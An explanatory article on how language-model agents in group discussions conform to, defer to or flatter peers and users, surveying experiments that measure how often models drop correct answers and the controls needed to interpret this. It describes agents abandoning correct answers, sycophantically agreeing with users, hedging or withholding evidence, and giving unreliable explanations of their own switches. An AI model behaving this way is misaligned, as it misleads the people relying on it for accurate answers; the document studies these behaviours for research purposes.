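# Approval-seeking and deference among language-model agents in groups: behaviour and measurement

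## What counts as approval-seeking or deference in a group of AI agents?

Approval-seeking and deference are patterns in what language-model agents write when they share a conversation with other agents or with people. An agent here is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that has been given a role and a task. Approval-seeking means changing what one says in ways that would please others or avoid their displeasure. Deference means moving one's stated answer towards another participant's because of who they are or how they speak. Developers put several agents on one problem partly because they hope the agents will correct each other, which requires agents to voice disagreement when they have good grounds for it. Experiments have repeatedly found agents giving up correct answers when their peers state wrong ones, but it is harder to tell how much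 of this is deference.

### How a group of agents holds a conversation

A language model keeps no memory of a discussion between turns, so at each turn a controlling program supplies its role, the task, any documents meant for it alone, and the transcript so far. The model writes a message, and the program adds it to the transcript for the other agents to read at their next turn. An agent therefore receives a colleague's opinion only as text, without facial expression or tone of voice unless somebody describes them.

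Most experiments run in rounds. In *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026), six models first judge a user's claim independently. In each later round, every agent sees its peers' latest answers and may change its own. The majority of the final answers becomes the group's answer. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compares a debate among equals with one in which a separate judge agent reads the arguments and decides. Both studies use live discussions, in which every participant is a running model that reads and answers the others.

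Other researchers use scripted peers, whose messages they write or generate in advance, so that every agent faces the same opposition. Because the scripted peers' positions are fixed, this design can measure whether an agent yields but not whether its objection would have persuaded anyone.

### Four agents and a release date

Suppose a software company has four agents choose between two release dates, 3 March and 17 March. The planning, marketing and support agents favour 3 March. Only the testing agent has the log from a trial upgrade, which shows that 40 of 2,000 accounts lost their saved settings and that the engineers expect to finish the repair on 14 March. The planning agent has just written that everyone seems happy with 3 March, and the testing agent writes next.

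An agent might object, "The upgrade wiped settings on 40 of 2,000 test accounts, and the repair will not be ready until the 14th. I favour 17 March." An observer can see that the agent raised this evidence despite three opposing messages. This does not show that the agent is independent in general, because an instruction to play the critical tester could produce the same objection, and the agent might drop the point a round later.

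The agent might instead switch. If it named 17 March in the first round and now names 3 March, it has conformed, in the sense that its answer moved to the group's. The switch could have several causes. Perhaps the marketing agent mentioned a contract penalty that outweighs 40 sets of lost settings, in which case the move was reasonable. The model's answer may also vary between runs regardless of what the other agents say, or the repetition of "3 March" may have made it more likely to give that date. If the observer never saw a first-round answer, they have evidence of agreement but not of a switch.

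A hedge is less obvious: "There may be some minor upgrade issues, though 3 March could still work." This message is weaker than the evidence in the log, because it omits how common the fault is and when it will be repaired. But some models write this way about everything, and it is reasonable to be unsure how much a fault in 2 per cent of test accounts matters. To attribute the hedging to the group, one would need to know how the same agent describes the same log when nobody has taken a position.

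Judging a compromise requires checking its content against the evidence. Releasing on 3 March to a handful of customers who have backed up their settings might be the best plan available. Releasing on 10 March, as a compromise between the dates, would still ship the fault, because the repair comes four days later. The second proposal looks more like conflict avoidance, but an agent that had misread the repair date would also write it.

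Silence is the hardest behaviour to interpret. If the testing agent passes, the other three decide without the log, but the transcript doesn't show why it passed. It may have withheld the log, failed to connect it with the choice of date, or considered it and judged it trivial. Silence also depends on the program, which may require a message from every agent or may never give the testing agent a turn.

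Many experiments allow only the first two of these responses. Kasprova and colleagues limit each agent to a single word for or against the user's claim. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, ask for a single letter. These designs make switching easy to count, but they don't measure hedges or compromises.

"Conformity" is the broad term for any movement towards the group's stated answer, whatever the cause. To call a switch deference, a researcher needs a comparison, such as the same message from a different speaker. To call it approval-seeking, the researcher needs a comparison in which the evidence stays fixed while the answer that would please the others changes. All three terms describe output, and none presupposes that an agent feels pressure, fears a quarrel or wishes to be liked. Bellina and colleagues study when models conform and explicitly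 leave open what produces the behaviour. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a comparison of human and AI flattery, treats AI flattery as a feature of messages and conversations, since an AI system has no self-interest in the conventional sense.

### What psychologists learned from people

The gap between an answer and the reason for it is familiar from research on humans. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which seven to nine male students announced in turn which of three lines matched a standard line. All but one were following the experimenter's instructions. On 12 of 18 trials, they all named a line that was plainly the wrong length, and the one real subject had to give his own judgment in front of them. People comparing such lines without pressure make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time, but Asch's 123 subjects chose the majority's wrong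 line in 36.8 per cent of their selections. About a quarter of them never did. *Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, reports that later repetitions still found considerable conformity, with some decline in North America.

Asch also interviewed the students. Some who yielded had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others were right. Some did not want to spoil the experimenter's results. Many suspected that the majority were just following the first speaker, but went along anyway. A few of those who held out had come to believe that the majority was correct, but thought it their duty to report what they saw. So students' answers were not a reliable guide to what they believed, whether they yielded or dissented.

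Two distinctions from the same decade try to sort out such cases, and most measurements on agents rest on them. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) introduced the first. It defines normative influence as "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another" and informational influence as an influence to accept what another person provides "as evidence about reality". If the testing agent takes three votes for 3 March as a sign that its colleagues know something, that fits the informational pattern. If it changes its answer only when the prompt rewards agreement or penalises dissent, that fits the normative one.

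Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two with 101 students and variations on Asch's task. Each student faced 24 wrong majorities over two series of judgments. Students who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction, while those who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons instead of speaking made 5.92. Another version kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the five groups with the fewest errors, and the average rose to 12.47. The prize was for accuracy, so following a wrong majority hurt the group's chances. Even so, 7 of the 15 students in that version spontaneously mentioned an obligation to the other members, and nobody in the version without a prize did.

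Deutsch and Gerard attributed the jump to normative influence, and the errors that persisted behind the partitions largely to informational influence. The second attribution is weaker, because they reported that many students had not realised their answers were anonymous. Deutsch and Gerard also expected the two influences usually to occur together, so the distinction does not classify every switch as one or the other. When students behind the partitions first wrote their own judgment on a signed sheet for the experimenter, their errors fell to 1.38. Many agent experiments include a round of independent first answers, which could similarly make agents less likely to switch if those answers stay in view, though a result from people cannot establish that for models.

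A student can fear ridicule without any prompting, but to apply the distinction to agents, an experimenter usually has to state the social stakes explicitly. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) did so in a single prompt with scripted peers, for example by stating that the vote would be public.

The second distinction is between public compliance and private acceptance, which is agreement that remains when the group cannot see the answer. In *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, Kelman (1953) had seventh-grade pupils listen to a speaker argue against the comic books most of them preferred, then write short essays on the subject. Some classes heard that everyone who agreed with the speaker would get a reward, and others heard that only a few would. Pupils with the assured reward agreed most in their essays. But on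 a questionnaire about a week later, pupils with the uncertain reward had changed their opinions more.

Kelman soon found the two-way split too coarse and replaced it with three processes in *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958), later summarised in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006). In compliance, a person accepts influence to gain a reward or approval, and the change shows only while the influencing party can observe it. In identification, the person accepts influence because of a relationship with that party, and the change lasts as long as the relationship is in mind. In internalization, the new position fits the person's own values, and the change needs neither observation nor reminder. Kelman tested this by playing recorded interviews about school segregation to Black college freshmen, with the speaker introduced as controlling rewards,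 as attractive or as credible. The students then filled in three questionnaires, one with the speaker watching, one with the speaker only in mind, and one with neither. The changes appeared under the conditions Kelman had predicted for each kind of speaker.

Research on agents mostly uses the older distinction between public compliance and private acceptance. The standard way to measure it is a private probe, a question the agent answers without the other participants seeing the reply. If the testing agent says 3 March to the group and 17 March in the probe, it has complied publicly without accepting privately. If it says 3 March both times, researchers count that as private acceptance. But the second answer may reflect only identification, Kelman's middle category, because the probe usually leaves the peers' messages in the agent's input, where they can still influence it. The same agent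 might well choose 17 March if given the log in a fresh conversation, so private acceptance in this sense is much weaker than internalization.

### Peers are not users

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering someone at the expense of accuracy. Researchers first studied it in models answering a single user, and linked it to training on human preferences (the 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues is a standard reference). They turned to sycophancy between agents more recently, as *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) points out.

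Yao and colleagues formally defined the extension as an agent's "excessive alignment with others, prioritizing harmony over its designated communication objectives". A debater fails in this way by abandoning a correct answer, and a judge by echoing a polished but mistaken argument. The definition is hard to apply because "prioritizing" refers to the agent's reason, which a record of answers cannot establish. One of their measures, the disagreement collapse rate, is even further from the behaviour of any single agent. It counts every debate that begins with at least one correct answer and ends without all agents being correct. A debate in which a testing agent argued for 17 March to the last round and persuaded nobody would therefore count as a collapse, although that agent had deferred to no one.

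The difference between users and peers matters because a user may have authority over the agent and a peer usually has none. If the company's product manager, as the user, reads the log and orders a release on 3 March, an agent that prepares the release is carrying out a decision that was the manager's to make. The planning agent has no such right, so its preference for 3 March counts only as much as the reasons or knowledge behind it. Even a user's authority is limited. The manager can set the date but cannot fix the upgrade fault by ordering a release, and an agent that called the upgrade safe to please the manager would be sycophantic in the original sense.

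Experiments can blur this distinction through the way they label messages. Chat models receive messages labelled as coming from the user, the developer ("system"), the model itself ("assistant") or an external tool. There is often no label for a peer, so the experimenter has to use one of these. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, measured the effect of this choice. They took 400 humanities questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, answered correctly with high confidence, and added arguments from three scripted peers for the same wrong answer. The model switched to that answer on 75.75 per cent of questions when the arguments arrived in a user message, 97.75 per cent when they appeared as the model's own earlier messages, and 98 per cent when they came as a tool result.

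In the first of those conditions, the "peers" spoke through the user's channel. In the second, the model read the wrong answer as its own earlier statement, so consistency with itself could explain the switch without any deference. A blunt assertion by the user alone moved the model on 44 per cent of questions. The higher rate with peers does not establish that this model defers more to peers than to users, because the peers also gave arguments and a closing line saying that all three agreed. With the names and closing line removed, their arguments moved the model on 35.75 per cent of questions, which is statistically indistinguishable from the rate for the user's assertion.

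The two pressures can also act together. Kasprova and colleagues ran discussions in which the user always endorsed a wrong answer and the agents saw both that endorsement and each other's replies. The researchers scored agreement with the user and treated conformity to peers as a separate phenomenon. But an agent that moves to the user's answer only after four peers have backed it fits both categories, and the final score alone cannot separate the two influences.

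Even when a user is the only one speaking, a model may agree for reasons other than seeking approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, factual questions together with a false claim. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an apparently credible source. Telling the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer made little difference.

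## How often do agents drop a correct answer when their peers disagree?

In published studies, agents drop anywhere from under a tenth of their correct answers to nearly all of them, and one 2025 benchmark includes both extremes. Models differ a great deal, but so do researchers' methods of counting, so this section must explain how the rates are calculated before presenting the results.

### Asking twice

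The basic test follows Asch. The experimenter asks a model a question without any peer answers, then asks it again in a fresh conversation where the prompt lists answers from several scripted peers, who usually all choose the same wrong option. The experimenter then compares the model's two answers to each question.

Suppose an agent answers 200 multiple-choice questions alone and gets 150 right. It then answers them again after seeing six peers back a wrong option on each. It keeps 105 of its 150 correct answers, switches to the peers' answer on 36 and picks another wrong option on 9. Of the 50 questions it first got wrong, it happens to get 5 right the second time.

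*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) defines the conformity rate as the share of originally correct answers that turn wrong, whichever wrong answer replaces them. Here that is 45 out of 150, or 30 per cent. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts only switches to the peers' answer, which gives 36 out of 150, or 24 per cent. Overall accuracy falls from 75 to 55 per cent, a loss of 20 points. The gap between accuracy loss and conformity rate can be larger in practice. For Gemma2-27B, an open model from Google, Weng and colleagues measured an accuracy loss of 22.8 points and a conformity rate of 39.7 per cent in the same condition.

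Of the 45 switches in the example, only 36 moved towards the group's answer. The other 9 might reflect confusion, or a model that wavers between options whenever it is asked twice. Zhu and colleagues saw a significant number of switches like these 9 on two of their datasets, one of factual questions and one of object counting.

### The first benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues tested four small open models, each in a raw version and a version trained to follow instructions. Each model answered questions alongside up to nine scripted peers. Among questions with a right answer, the researchers used only those the model had answered correctly on its own. All the models conformed to some degree, but the instruction-trained versions conformed less than the raw ones.

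In the study's most useful control, each peer gave a randomly chosen wrong answer instead of all giving the same one. Adding more peers then had little effect on the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This suggests that the wrong answers had to match to mislead this model, and that neither the dialogue format nor the presence of wrong answers was enough. The control does not show whether the model responded to agreement between speakers or to repetition of the same text.

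Weng and colleagues built a larger benchmark, BenchForm, from 3,299 multiple-choice questions, most of which require several steps of reasoning. They tested eleven models under five arrangements. In the first, the model answers alone. In the second and third, six scripted peers answer before it, either all correctly or all wrongly. In the fourth, called "Trust", the peers answer correctly for several rounds and then all give the same wrong answer. In the fifth, called "Doubt", they answer wrongly for several rounds and then all give the right answer. Nobody tells the model which of the earlier answers were correct.

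When six peers all answered wrongly and had no history of earlier answers, Llama3.1-70B dropped 9.2 per cent of its correct answers and Qwen2-7B dropped 95.3 per cent. The largest models from five families dropped 23.5 per cent on average. That average rose to 31.3 per cent when the peers had first given a run of correct answers. Llama3-70B accounted for much of the rise, going from 14.7 to 44.4 per cent, while Gemma2-27B fell from 39.7 to 28.4 per cent.

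The highest average, 47.2 per cent, came from the Doubt arrangement. Weng and colleagues also report this as a conformity rate, but a model that errs while six peers state the right answer disagrees with the group. It may distrust peers who were wrong before, or it may have picked up a pattern of wrong answers from the earlier rounds. Neither is conformity in the ordinary sense, so estimates of how often agents yield should exclude this figure.

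Weng and colleagues also asked the models to explain 514 switched answers. Llama3-70B acknowledged the influence of its peers in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B in only 7 of 260. Yet Qwen2-72B had the higher conformity rate, 28.9 per cent, when six peers gave wrong answers without a history. A model's explanation of why it switched is evidently a poor guide to how often it switches. Asking the models to double-check their answers cut Llama3-70B's conformity rate under Trust from 44.4 to 22.8 per cent but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5 to 45.0 per cent.

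### Shared history, allies and hard questions

The Trust arrangement mixes a record of accuracy with a record of agreement, because peers who answered the earlier questions correctly also agreed with the model whenever it was right. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, varied the record of agreement directly. Their benchmark, KAIROS, imitates a quiz contest with 3,000 test questions. Each prompt contains earlier rounds in which the peers matched the model's own answers 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the time. The researchers call this percentage "trust", but it counts agreement with the model's mistakes as much as agreement with its correct answers. The published version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models under Multi-Agent Social Interactions*, uses the better word "rapport".

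Qwen2.5-14B gave more weight to peers who had agreed with it in earlier rounds, whether or not they were now right. When peers chose the most tempting wrong option, the model kept 67.5 per cent of its correct answers if they had never agreed with it before, and 54.0 per cent if they always had. When peers chose the least plausible option, the corresponding shares were 73.6 and 51.2 per cent. When the model was wrong and the peers were right, earlier agreement raised the share of errors it corrected from 67.1 to 72.5 per cent.

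Song and colleagues found that models usually lost more correct answers than they gained. Some of that loss follows from the experiment's design, in which each peer has only about a one in three chance of stating the correct answer, whether the model starts out right or wrong. An agent that is right more often than that on its own will tend to lose accuracy by listening to such peers, even if it would respond sensibly to a more competent group.

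The effects of group size and unanimity are easier to study when the right answer is obvious. Bellina and colleagues adapted Asch's method to twelve open models that can read images, asking them to match a line by length, a square by colour or a box by its number of dots. They kept only images on which a model, when alone, gave the right answer with a probability of essentially 1. They then showed the model wrong answers from up to ten peers and measured the probability it assigned to the wrong answer.

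In most models that probability climbed steadily as the group grew, in some cases almost to 1. A few of the larger models levelled off at three or four peers, as people do. For Qwen2.5-32B on the colour task, conformity fell markedly when a fifth of the peers answered correctly, and almost vanished when half did. When the prompt assigned the model to an arbitrary group, such as "Group X", it conformed more to answers from members of that group than to answers from another.

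A dissenting peer can reduce conformity even when its own answer is wrong. When Zhu and colleagues added one peer who gave a different wrong answer from everybody else, conformity fell clearly in the two models that had been most prone to it. In BenchForm, however, Qwen2-72B's conformity rate under Trust rose from about 30 to about 40 per cent when one of the six peers disagreed with the rest and gave the correct answer. Weng and colleagues suggest that a lone dissenter can increase conformity, but in their design that dissenter had answered wrongly in all the earlier rounds, so the model may have had some reason to discount its answer.

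People conform more on hard questions, and so do models. Zhu and colleagues compared 57 academic subjects and found a strong negative correlation (−0.777) between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on a subject and its conformity there. Models also conformed more often on questions where they were initially less confident. Bellina and colleagues varied difficulty by making the two colours more or less alike, and found that it had the same effect. With difficulty held fixed, however, a model's confidence did not predict its conformity. The two findings may be compatible, because Bellina and colleagues discarded every image about which a model was unsure and so could compare only levels of confidence close to certainty.

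### Frontier models in October 2026

All the models in these tests are now well behind the frontier. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six models between 13 and 19 October 2026: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. They used a few questions and asked each one many times.

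The task was to fill the blank in ten English sentences. In one, a student who has studied for weeks sees trigonometry in her exam and cannot shake a feeling of "____". Each model first filled each blank freely 100 times, and any word it wrote at least five times counted as preferred. Another model then supplied words the tested model had never written for that blank, at three distances in meaning from its favourite. For "dread", a near word was "anxiety", a more distant one was "unease" and a far one was "excitement".

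The model then answered multiple-choice questions, each offering two of these words and two fillers. It answered each question 100 times alone, in separate conversations, and then 100 times each with one, two, five and ten other participants' answers in the prompt. These participants all chose the distractor, which is the one of the two words that the model had picked less often alone.

The conformity shift is the distractor's share of answers when the group is present minus its share when the model answers alone. For example, when Claude Opus 5.5 chose between "dread" and "unease", it picked "unease" 8 times in 100 alone, 36 times after one participant had chosen it, and 98 times after ten had, a final shift of 90 percentage points.

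The size of the shift depended above all on which word the group backed:

| Word backed by the group, against the model's favourite | Average shift with ten peers | Questions with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|
| Another word the model itself often writes | 49 points | 31 of 36 |
| A near word it never wrote | 30 points | 38 of 60 |
| A word with partly similar meaning that it never wrote | 24 points | 28 of 60 |
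| A word far in meaning | 0 points | 0 of 60 |

For pairs of preferred words, a single peer produced an average shift of 22 points. The averages rose as the number of peers increased to five, then changed by less than 3 points between five and ten. Some individual shifts shrank between five and ten peers, such as GPT-6 Sol's move from "dread" to "anxiety", which fell from 96 of 100 trials to 68.

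Each model's average shift on preferred words ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These averages are weak evidence for a ranking, because each model faced its own preferred words and the number of such questions ranged from two for Gemini 4 Argon to eight for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Every model showed the same overall pattern, and none shifted by more than 2 points on average in questions that included a far word.

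Most of these shifts are between acceptable answers, so "dropping a correct answer" describes them poorly. "Breathtaking" and "spectacular" both suit the view from a mountain, and a model that switches between them has not made a mistake. The far words are the closest equivalent to the wrong lines in Asch's experiments. Calling a plain-looking soup surprisingly "disgusting" does not fit the contrast in the sentence, and models rarely gave that answer however many peers did. On this evidence, frontier models readily follow a bare list of answers when the alternative is acceptable, but hardly ever when it is plainly worse.

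This may not hold for all errors. Qwen2.5-14B abandoned nearly half its correct answers for the least plausible option when friendly peers backed that option, and the models in the visual tests abandoned answers they had been certain of. Those models are older and mostly much smaller, so the newer ones may be better at resisting. The tasks also differ. In a hard reasoning problem, even the least plausible option may be difficult to rule out, whereas anyone fluent in English can see that "disgusting" does not fit. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also gave their participants no arguments or track record, both of which a real colleague would have.

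They link the preferred words to informational influence, reasoning that the group may settle a choice the model was already undecided about. They link the other words to something closer to normative influence. They use these terms only as labels, but even then the fit is loose, because nothing in the prompt rewarded agreement and a word can be acceptable to a model that didn't write it in 100 attempts.

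### What a single answer hides

A chat model's answers normally vary between runs, so it may change its answer between one trial alone and one with peers even if the peers have no effect. Suppose a model picks the distractor in 20 per cent of trials, with or without peers. If an experimenter asks it once alone and then once with peers, there is a 16 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.2) that it will give its usual answer first and the distractor second, which the experimenter would record as a switch to the group. With 100 trials in each condition, the model would pick the distractor about equally often in both, so the apparent conformity would disappear.

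Some researchers, including Zhu and colleagues, avoid this randomness by making the model always give its most probable answer. But the experimenter then sees a change only when a different answer becomes the most probable. On a question with two possible answers, for example, peers could raise the probability of the wrong one from 5 to 45 per cent without any visible effect, while a rise from 45 to 55 per cent would look like a complete reversal.

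Repeated sampling also shows when a model moves away from the group's answer. On a question about a gallery that was almost empty despite free entry, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose "deserted" over "empty" in 43 of 100 trials when answering alone, but in only 2 when five or ten participants had all chosen "deserted". Only two questions in the experiment showed a significant fall of this kind. In a test that sampled one answer per question, such a case would look like independence, although the peers had plainly influenced the model.

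### When no answer is right

Agents also follow majorities when there is no correct answer. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave groups of agents two arbitrary options and assigned each agent one at random. At every step, one agent saw a list of all the others with their current choices and then chose again. Nobody instructed the agents to agree. After an average of ten turns each, groups of 50 agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus had reached complete agreement in all 20 simulations. Groups running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku did not reach complete agreement in any simulation.

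One equation described nearly all the models:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

Here *P* is the probability that an agent chooses the first option, and *m* is that option's lead as a fraction of the group. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If 35 of 50 agents hold the first option and 15 hold the second, *m* is 0.4. In that group, an agent with a β of 0 picks each option half the time. An agent with a β of 1 joins the majority 69 per cent of the time, and one with a β of 3 joins it 92 per cent of the time.

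A lasting majority can form only if β exceeds 1. For a group to agree completely within a reasonable time, β must exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents. In most models β fell as the group grew, so each of these models had a group size beyond which complete agreement became impractical. That limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

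The experiment shows that some models follow a majority even when its choice carries no information about which option is better, so learning from better-informed peers cannot explain every case of conformity. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) quotes De Marzo describing the set-up as having "no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". The models were not deferring to any particular agent, and following the majority was not an error because the two options were equally good.

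The same habit can lead agents to a position they would not choose individually. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated nine models on 100 pairs of opinions where the models did have leanings of their own. Populations could settle stably on the position their members disfavoured. Dolan reports that a few agents programmed never to change their opinion could push a population into that state, and that it stayed there after the researchers removed them.

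A group can settle on an answer that its members don't individually prefer, even when no agent ever sees a majority. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which two agents at a time each pick one of two words and score points if they match. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters. Agreement is the goal of this game, so reaching it is not a lapse. Starting from nearly identical individual tendencies, groups running on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 converged on "his", while groups running on Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B converged on "her". For another pair of words, Llama 3.1 agents individually preferred one but tended to settle on the other in groups of six or more.

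## How much of the switching would happen without any peers?

Much of the switching would happen without peers in the models that researchers have tested with suitable controls. The alone-then-group test counts any difference between a model's two answers as the peers' effect, but the two prompts usually differ in several ways. The second prompt often includes a request to answer again, and it is always longer. The added text contains a wrong answer attributed to other participants. The prompt may also include or omit the model's first answer. Any of these differences could change the reply.

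In the release-date example, the testing agent names 17 March when alone and 3 March after three colleagues have named that date. An experimenter could ask it to reconsider without showing it the colleagues' messages, or could put "The release date should be 3 March" in the prompt without saying who wrote it. If the agent switches just as often in these versions, its switch in the group is no evidence that it defers to colleagues. If it switches less often, only the difference between the two switching rates could be due to deference.

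### The same answer with nobody saying it

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) kept the wrong answer in the prompt but removed the speaker. The study tested six open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters (learned numbers whose count roughly indicates a model's size). The multiple-choice questions came from seven datasets covering school science, academic subjects, common misconceptions and reasoning puzzles.

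Hu and Qu first asked each model a question and recorded the probability it gave each option. They then showed the model its own answer, inserted six lines that all stated the wrong option it had given the highest probability, and asked again. Like Zhu and colleagues, they always took the most probable option as the model's answer, which removes random variation between runs.

The rates below are shares of initially correct answers that turned wrong, pooled over all models and datasets:

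| What the model read before answering again | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question carefully | 19.7% |
| "The answer is X", six times, with nobody named | 66.5% |
| The same lines from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| Chattier lines from Alice, Bob and others | 66.8% |
| The same lines from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

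With the panel, 79.4 per cent of the answers turned wrong, compared with 66.5 per cent when the same wrong answer appeared with no speaker attached. Hu and Qu call the second rate the speaker-free floor. The panel therefore adds 12.9 points, less than a fifth of the 69.1 points (79.4 − 10.3) that a comparison of only the first and last rows would suggest. Most of the 12.9 points came from the sentence that introduced the panel, and few came from the word "Expert" in front of each line.

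Labelling the lines "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on produced a pooled switching rate 9.1 points below the floor. Comparing this version only with the request to double-check would suggest a social effect of 47 points, although the labels had, if anything, made the models less likely to switch. The labels lowered the rate in four models, most of all in Qwen2.5-7B (from 91.8 to 60.9 per cent), but raised it in Gemma-2-9B (from 42.0 to 48.5 per cent) and Llama-3.1-8B (from 68.6 to 77.8 per cent). In those two models, merely mentioning people may increase switching.

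Some of the switching without peers is probably disruption caused by adding text, whatever the text says. Hu and Qu also ran each version with six lines stating the correct option. On questions the models had already answered correctly, 25.7 per cent of answers turned wrong after the unattributed lines, even though those lines agreed with the model. One way to allow for this is to subtract the loss after correct lines from the loss after wrong ones, which leaves 40.8 percentage points for the unattributed lines, 32.6 for the labelled people and 63.7 for the panel. By this calculation, the panel adds about 23 points to the effect of the unattributed lines instead of 13, but the unattributed lines still account for nearly two-thirds of the panel's total.

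### What the models were responding to

The effect did not depend on repeating the exact wording. When Hu and Qu phrased each of the six unattributed lines differently, the models lost 65.9 per cent of their correct answers, almost the same as before. Mentioning an answer letter was not enough to cause a loss that large. When the lines named an option that did not exist, such as (E) on a four-choice question, the loss fell to 15.2 per cent, below the figure for the neutral reminders.

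How the prompt described the lines mattered much more. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, six lines with no description turned 97.0 per cent of correct answers wrong. The rate was 91.5 per cent when the prompt attributed the lines to a person, 98.9 per cent when it attributed them to a retrieved reference, and 52.0 per cent when it presented them as an unrelated random string. This suggests that the models partly treated the lines as evidence and discounted them when given a reason to. But text labelled random still turned about half of their correct answers wrong, which is hard to justify as a reasonable response to evidence.

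"Repeated text" is a slightly misleading name for this rival explanation, because having the wrong answer in the prompt once seems to have caused most of the switching. Hu and Qu varied the number of lines in the same two models and found that a single unattributed line turned 91.6 per cent of correct answers wrong, while six copies turned 74.7 per cent. (The formats differed, so these levels can't be compared with those in the previous paragraph.) With named speakers, the loss was 51.3 per cent for one, 68.6 for three and 62.7 for six. Hu and Qu suggest that models may treat repeated assertions as accumulating evidence, but the falling rate for copied lines counts against that.

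A model trained on human text may read a sentence such as "The answer is C" as somebody's testimony even when the prompt names nobody. These sentences also come with a request to answer again, so the model might take them as a hint from whoever is asking, which would be closer to sycophancy towards a user. Hu and Qu accept that the models may read the text as evidence, and use "speaker-free" only to mean that the prompt names no person, group or majority. When they asked the models to explain such switches, only 2.9 per cent of the explanations referred to other people or a consensus. This is weak support for the speaker-free reading, because such explanations are unreliable.

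A model that switches when no peers appear in the prompt is not seeking their approval, because absent peers cannot reward agreement. In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, most of the effect looks informational. For models like these, a conformity rate from a benchmark without a no-peer control is therefore an upper limit on deference to peers, and the true rate may be much lower.

It is unclear how far this applies to larger models. All six models date from 2024, and none was large even by that year's standards. Within the Qwen family, the floor rose with size, from 62.1 per cent in the smallest model to 91.8 per cent in the largest, so size alone does not remove it. But the frontier models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested hardly ever switched to a plainly unsuitable word, so their floor for obvious errors is presumably low. Their floor for acceptable words is unknown, because the experiment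 had no version with an unattributed word.

### Answers that change on their own

Hu and Qu repeated part of their test with the options hidden, so the models had to answer in their own words. The two models tested this way lost 75.4 per cent of their correct answers after the unattributed lines. They still lost nearly half, only 26.5 points less, after a plain request to double-check with no wrong answer in the prompt.

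Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured this kind of instability before they counted anything as conformity. Five agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, independently answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. They disagreed on 1,048 of them, and complete records for 1,040 gave 5,200 pairs of one agent and one question. Starting from each agent's first answer, Hao and colleagues then ran separate second rounds. In the control, the agent saw only its own earlier answer and a request to reconsider. In the peer version, it also saw the four other agents' answers. (A further version added the others' reasoning.)

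When the agents reconsidered their answers without seeing any peers, they changed 1,923 of 5,200 (37.0 per cent) and kept the other 3,277. When they could see their peers' answers, they switched to a peer's answer in 960 of those 3,277 cases (29.3 per cent). Hao and colleagues use the term "strict conformity" only for these 960 switches. Some of the switches were corrections, so 29.3 per cent is not an error rate.

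The agents changed 2,436 answers after seeing their peers' answers, but only 960 of those changes, or 39.4 per cent, meet the strict definition of influence. An ordinary before-and-after comparison would also have counted the other 1,476. In 1,342 of these, the agent also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, though not always to the same one. In the remaining 134, it moved to an answer that no peer had given.

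Even the strict count may be too high or too low. It leaves out every agent that changed its answer in both versions, including any that changed because of peers when they were in view. It also includes some chance changes, because each agent reconsidered alone only once. Of the agents that changed alone, 581 kept their answer when they saw the others' answers. If peers had no effect, about as many should have kept their answer alone and changed it with peers in view, but 1,094 did. The excess of 513 is 9.9 per cent of all pairs, whereas the 960 cases of strict conformity are 18.5 per cent. The smaller figure is probably too low, because seeing a peer with the same answer might keep an agent from changing its own.

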